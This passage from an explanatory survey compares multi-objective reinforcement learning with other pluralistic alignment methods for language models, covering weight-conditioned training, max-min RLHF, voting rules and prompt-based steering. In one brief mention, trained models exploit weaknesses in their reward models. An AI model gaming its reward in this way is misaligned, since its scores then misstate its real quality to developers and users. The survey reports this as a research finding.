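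*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) generalises this into a framework but reports no experiments. The agent starts with a default policy or, for a returning user, the policy that suited them last time. It then reads signals such as the user's facial expressions and tone of voice, and adjusts the weight of each objective according to the strength of the reaction and the gap between the reward it obtained and an ideal level. It can switch directly to the policy that best fits the new weights, or move one step along the Pareto front. Small steps make its behaviour look more stable, but large corrections take longer.

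The framework assumes that the agent can work out what a user is reacting to. Someone who frowns at a cleaning robot might find it too noisy or too slow, or might be frowning about something else. Reactions are also a risky guide to safety, because a correct refusal may annoy the user. And the agent can correct itself only after a misstep, which is tolerable when a chatbot has been too wordy but not when a medical decision is irreversible. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the agent "one step behind" the user. They suggest adding explanations and ways to repair any harm, and using the approach alongside methods that predict preferences in advance.

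### Language models with adjustable weights

Training a separate language model for every trade-off is expensive. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, Rewarded Soups. Developers make one copy of a pre-trained model for each objective, fine-tune each copy on its own objective, and then average the copies' internal parameters θ according to the user's weights:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

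With two objectives, developers train two models and can blend them by averaging their parameters in any proportion. But they don't train the blends, so a 50–50 average may not give the best 50–50 trade-off between the objectives.

By October 2026, researchers could train one model to follow the weights directly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents a model that reads a short instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", before the user's question. During training, the method picks a set of weights, lets the model answer, and rewards it with the weighted sum of the scores. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the resulting model could hardly vary its balance between humour and helpfulness. The final method therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

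The team tested it on Llama 2 7B with up to three objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 101.94 for eleven separately trained models. The single model matched or beat the separately trained ones, and it kept its lead when the researchers rescored the answers with reward models not used in training. In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. The model lists species when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about local laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

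An adjustable balance is worth offering only if the objectives conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, David Tsoi and Esra Dönmez of the University of Stuttgart tested whether developers can identify such conflicts before training. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives and trained 7-billion-parameter models at several weights for each pair. They used MODPO, which learns directly from preference pairs and isn't strictly reinforcement learning, but uses objective weights in the same way as multi-objective reinforcement learning.

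They measured the conflict rate and the correlation in advance. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in which the two objectives favour different responses. The correlation shows whether the starting model's more helpful answers also score higher on the other objective. The table lists these measurements and the weights at which training improved both objectives. Verbosity appears twice because they trained towards longer and towards shorter answers.

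| Objective paired with helpfulness | Ratings by | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Humans | 0.98 | 2.7% | At every weight |
| Coherence | Humans | 0.91 | 6.7% | At every weight |
| Complexity | Humans | 0.10 | 20.2% | At 2 of 5 weights |
| Verbosity | Humans | −0.16 | 22.6% | At one weight |
| Concision | Humans | 0.16 | 77.4% | Never |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18.1% | Never |
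| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16.4% | Never |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19.2% | Never |

For the objectives that humans rated, the measurements predicted well whether the models would face a trade-off. Correctness and helpfulness rose together at every weight, so one model can serve both and users don't need to choose between them. Concision and helpfulness conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and the models had to give up one for the other.

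For the objectives that GPT-4 had rated, high correlations wrongly suggested that honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness would improve along with helpfulness. All three got worse at every weight. Much of this apparent conflict came from long and repetitive answers. Some models averaged up to about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed repetition and generated new answers from the same models, the answers were less than half as long and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They could not tell whether the answers had really improved or the scoring model simply penalized repetition. Either way, a developer who relied on the first scores might have asked users to choose between honesty and helpfulness without good evidence that the two conflict.

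In a second experiment, they tested how well a few trained models can cover the trade-offs between them. They trained six models at different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared two shortcuts with training a model directly at each new target weight. One shortcut merges the parameters of the two nearest models, and the other uses the single nearest model. The gap from direct training, averaged over the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, was 1.14 points for merging, 1.69 for the nearest of the six models, and 2.40 for the nearest of only three. Merging did not always come closest to direct training, and it missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin when 90% of the weight was on helpfulness. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

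Letting users adjust the weights can also make output less safe. In these tests, which included prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, average harmlessness fell as the weight on helpfulness rose. Tsoi and Dönmez leave it to governance to decide which trade-offs to offer. Developers could set a minimum weight for harmlessness, but the effect of a given weight depends on the training data and how the model generates its answers. A minimum harmlessness score, similar to the thresholds in Xiong and Singh's method, would address the outcome more directly.

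### More than a few objectives

The number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each weight is a multiple of 10%, there are 11 possible weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 92,378 for the ten basic human values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which Vamplew and colleagues use as an example. For those ten values, Rewarded Soups would need only ten trained models, and weight conditioning only one. Developers would still have to check that the results were good across all the weightings.

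Recent experiments have involved few objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez balanced two at a time, while Lee and colleagues and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues balanced up to three. The 2024 proposal does cite a language-model system that adjusts the balance of 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, to the context. This system is evidence that developers can score many qualities at once, but letting each user set the balance is a different task. The proposal suggests that problems with more objectives may need fundamentally different methods, as they often have in other areas of optimisation.

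Grouping people can reduce the problem, since a system does not need to learn trade-offs that nobody wants. In the car task, four to six groups were enough to represent 28 simulated people fairly well. Simulations cannot show whether a thousand real people would fall into a similarly small number of groups.

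## How it compares with other pluralistic methods

MORL requires more detailed feedback than standard RLHF, and usually more training. The best alternative depends on what feedback developers have and whether the system must act or only inform people.

### One reward from pooled feedback

Standard RLHF needs the least information of these methods. It uses only overall preferences between responses, with no record of who expressed them. It produces one model for everyone, which is enough when people largely agree or when the objectives improve together, as correctness and helpfulness did in Tsoi and Dönmez's tests.

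When people disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled feedback fits the larger group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) mixed feedback from two simulated groups in different proportions and trained one reward model on each mixture. The table gives the share of each group's choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
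| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the model already did slightly worse than guessing for the minority. A developer could easily miss this poor performance, because overall accuracy on test data with the same ten-to-one mixture would be about 69%, almost the same as with equal groups.

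Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much a group loses by using a shared model instead of one built for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but when groups want different things, any shared model will serve at least one of them less well than its own model would.

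*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a more favourable account of pooling. If utilities are linear, as the paper assumes, and the training questions match those in use, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person as picking a random annotator for each question and following their choice. If annotators also choose with perfect consistency, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. However, a large group's mild preferences can outweigh a small group's strong ones. The result also depends on the model varying its answers. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers, a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer will give the one they prefer every time.

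### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed as a remedy, needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which group that person belongs to. Developers choose the number of groups. The method assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. It then trains a single language model by finding the group *u* with the lowest expected reward at each step and updating the model in that group's favour. The goal is to find the policy π that achieves:

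max over π of [min over *u* of E(rᵤ)] − β × (distance of π from the starting model)

Apart from its distance penalty, max-min RLHF is a MORL problem with one objective per group and the minimum as its welfare function. The Gini rule approaches the minimum as all its weight moves to the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) discusses max-min RLHF alongside multi-objective RLHF with linear weights.

Max-min RLHF can be seen as a welfare function that averages each group's reward over prompts and responses, then takes the minimum across groups. In the example with Ana and Ben, it would therefore prefer the coin toss, with average returns of (5,5), to the compromise, with (4,4). It also compares reward levels between groups, so the arbitrary zero of each learned reward can change which group counts as worst off.

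Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators and judge the results on 50 prompts. Across three pairs of groups, the max-min models beat the original model 55.6% to 60.0% of the time by the second group's standards. Single-reward models trained with that group outnumbered ten to one beat it 45.0% to 46.0% of the time. But the researchers describe learning the max-min rewards from groups of equal size, so single-reward models trained on equal groups are a fairer comparison. Those scored 52.0% to 54.0%, so the max-min models' advantage over them is much smaller.

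Max-min RLHF suits a product with a few distinct groups, none of which may fall behind. It is less suitable when a tiny gain for one group would mean a large loss for everyone else, and a MORL designer can then choose a welfare function that gives less weight to the worst-off group. If priorities may change after training, a multi-policy method is a better fit.

Another option is to guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare. *Algorithmic Impact* treats max-min as the special case in which designers set everyone's guarantee at the highest level that all can reach together. Its tests used the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Pooled RLHF left some of them worse off than a random choice between responses would have. Guarantees limited or removed this harm, but average welfare fell as the guarantees became stricter. Most of that decline came from a small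 number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without a large loss to everyone else.

### Presenting several views or matching a population

Some systems do not need to settle a disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, a model gives one answer that presents the range of reasonable views. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, distinguishes both from steerable pluralism, in which a model follows a stated perspective or value. The survey counts adjustable objective weights as a form of steerability.

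They illustrate the differences with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" The table adapts their example, with hypothetical survey shares and objective weights.

| Approach | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Views that people have judged reasonable | One answer explaining the cases for wide expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change |
| Distributional | A survey in which these views have 50%, 30% and 20% support | Over many runs, answers favouring each view 50%, 30% and 20% of the time |
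| MORL | Weights of 0.7 on access for people with limited mobility and 0.3 on clean air | One recommendation, such as expansion with exemptions |

A MORL agent carries out one chosen trade-off, so it does not by itself provide either of the other outputs. An operator could pick among its policies at random in proportion to public support, or merge answers from several policies into one. But policies on the Pareto front may not match the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani warn that reweighting a system's components cannot restore a perspective missing from all of them. For example, if nobody scored the effect on local shops, the merged answer might not mention it.

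Overton pluralism is the better choice when users want to decide for themselves, but it is little help to a city's traffic controller, which has to either open or close a street. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to estimate public opinion, but it is a poor basis for advice because each user gets a view drawn at random.

Each approach also needs its own test. An Overton answer should cover the views that people support without adding ones that nobody holds. A test of distributional pluralism should check each group as well as the overall population. In another example from the survey, two groups of equal size support an option at rates of 80% and 20%. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall rate of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

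Wu and Bodhwani's classification covers whose judgements define success, as well as what the model should do. They left Tsoi and Dönmez's study of adjustable weights out of their main table because it did not specify a human population. Such experiments leave a gap in the evidence for MORL because they show that users can change a model's behaviour, but not that any setting represents what a particular group wants.

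### Who decides, and by what rule

MORL leaves the choice of stakeholders and welfare function to the system's designers. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, deals with those choices directly. Its methods take people's rankings, ratings or votes and return a collective ranking or a winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it.

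The rule can matter as much as the votes. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank options A, B and C, and three respected rules pick three different winners:

- A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
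- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

Conitzer and colleagues also show how people can manipulate a rule. Suppose one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but the first evaluator can lower that to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Under the Gini rule or max-min, people can also gain influence by understating how well a policy serves them.

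Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner under some voting rules. The Borda count, which pooled RLHF resembles, is very vulnerable to this, and chatbots often produce near-identical responses.

None of these rules settles who has the right to choose the rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), which examines language models that make recommendations to groups, separates that question from whether a model applies a given rule correctly and how it combines preferences when nobody specifies one. MORL makes the rule explicit but does not establish who may choose it, and *Algorithmic Impact* likewise leaves that question to governance. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further, arguing that better technical design cannot settle whose interests count and calling for institutions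 through which affected people can contest a system's objectives over time. This argument supports keeping the rule open to revision, which multi-policy methods make easier, but a city would still have to decide which rule to start with.

Deliberation and collective rule-writing let people discuss principles before anyone turns them into scores. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to revise and compare responses for training. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and others, drew on public input for the principles. Wu and Bodhwani list, among newer work, Rachel Freedman's 2026 proposal for a "dynamic artificial democracy", which allows for preferences that change over time.

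Written principles are easier to debate than reward weights, and developers do not need a separate dataset for each principle. But principles such as "protect privacy" and "be helpful" do not specify how much helpfulness to give up for more privacy. Where that balance matters, a group could agree on the principles first, then use MORL to compare the possible trade-offs.

### Training compared with prompting

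Developers can also skip training and either describe the desired balance in the prompt or adjust the model's word choices as it writes. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, May 2026) compared these approaches while testing its own method.

MATO runs the language model with a separate prompt for each objective, such as "use concise language". It compares how likely the next token (a word or part of a word) is with and without that prompt, and uses the difference as a makeshift reward R̂. As the response grows, MATO adds up these rewards for each objective *k* and shifts weight towards any that are falling behind:

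new weight of *k* ∝ user's weight of *k* × exp(−R̂ₖ/τ)

A large τ keeps the weights close to the user's choice, while a small one favours the neglected objectives more strongly, much as max-min does. MATO then combines the predictions from all the prompts and refines the result before choosing each token.

The main test of control varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 20 percentage points. The trained methods moved smoothly between the two but generally scored lower overall. Prompting and OPAD, an existing method that adjusts generation, scored higher, but their trade-offs were unevenly spaced. Luo and colleagues report that MATO combined high scores with better control than the other untrained methods.

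The low scores of the trained methods are puzzling because the same reward models were used to train and grade them. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test prompts differed from the training data. They also say the trained models tended to exploit weaknesses in the reward models, but doing so would normally raise their scores. The team compared its own method with rivals it had trained itself, so the result needs to be repeated independently.

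The costs are easier to compare.

| Method | What developers train | Training hours | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | A model for each set of weights | 143.77 | 0.05 |
| MOD | A model for each objective | 131.43 | 0.12 |
| RiC | One model that reads the weights in its prompt | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| OPAD | Nothing | 0 | 0.10 |
| MATO | Nothing | 0 | 0.16 |

At these speeds, a 300-token answer takes 48 seconds with MATO and 15 with MORLHF or RiC. Running MATO's prompts in parallel cut its time to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token.

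In a second test, each request came with four equally important preferences, and GPT-4o judged the responses. When Qwen3-8B did not see the preferences, 43% of its responses satisfied all four. The share rose to 70% when the prompt listed them, 74% with OPAD and 75% with MATO, so prompting alone provided most of the gain. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 21% without the preferences, 31% with prompting and 39% with MATO. Because the weights were always equal, the test does not measure how precisely users can control the balance between preferences.

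Prompting is a sensible first choice when objectives change often or users invent new ones. Training makes more sense for a busy service with stable objectives, where users need predictable control and extra seconds per answer add up. Training is also better for agents that act over many steps, because MATO balances objectives within a single response and does not keep the running totals that long-term fairness requires.

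### Combining methods

Developers can use several of these methods together because they apply at different stages. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function before training to decide whose feedback to collect. An AI model predicts most people's preferences cheaply, but less accurately for some people than for others. The method allocates a limited number of human labels where they would raise welfare most. One setting moves the welfare function from the average towards max-min, and another gives priority to a chosen group.

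When the method favoured both a chosen group and poorly represented people, using "human" labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. These "human" labels came from a dataset of synthetic preferences for role-played characters, so results with real annotators might differ.

Conitzer and colleagues describe two designs that fit MORL closely. In one, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate a response, and a welfare function combines the ratings into a reward. This is the jury design with simulated jurors. The other design replaces the people with ethical principles. The system learns to score responses on each principle separately, then learns how to combine the scores. A citizens' assembly could therefore write the principles that a MORL system uses as its objectives.

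Any combination still needs limits on what users may ask for. Wu and Bodhwani treat these safety limits as normative choices, like the choice between serving the average and protecting the worst off. A limit can remove a view from an Overton answer, change the shares in a distributional one, or block some settings of a steerable model. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report what they restrict, who set the limit, and whether it silences some populations more than others.
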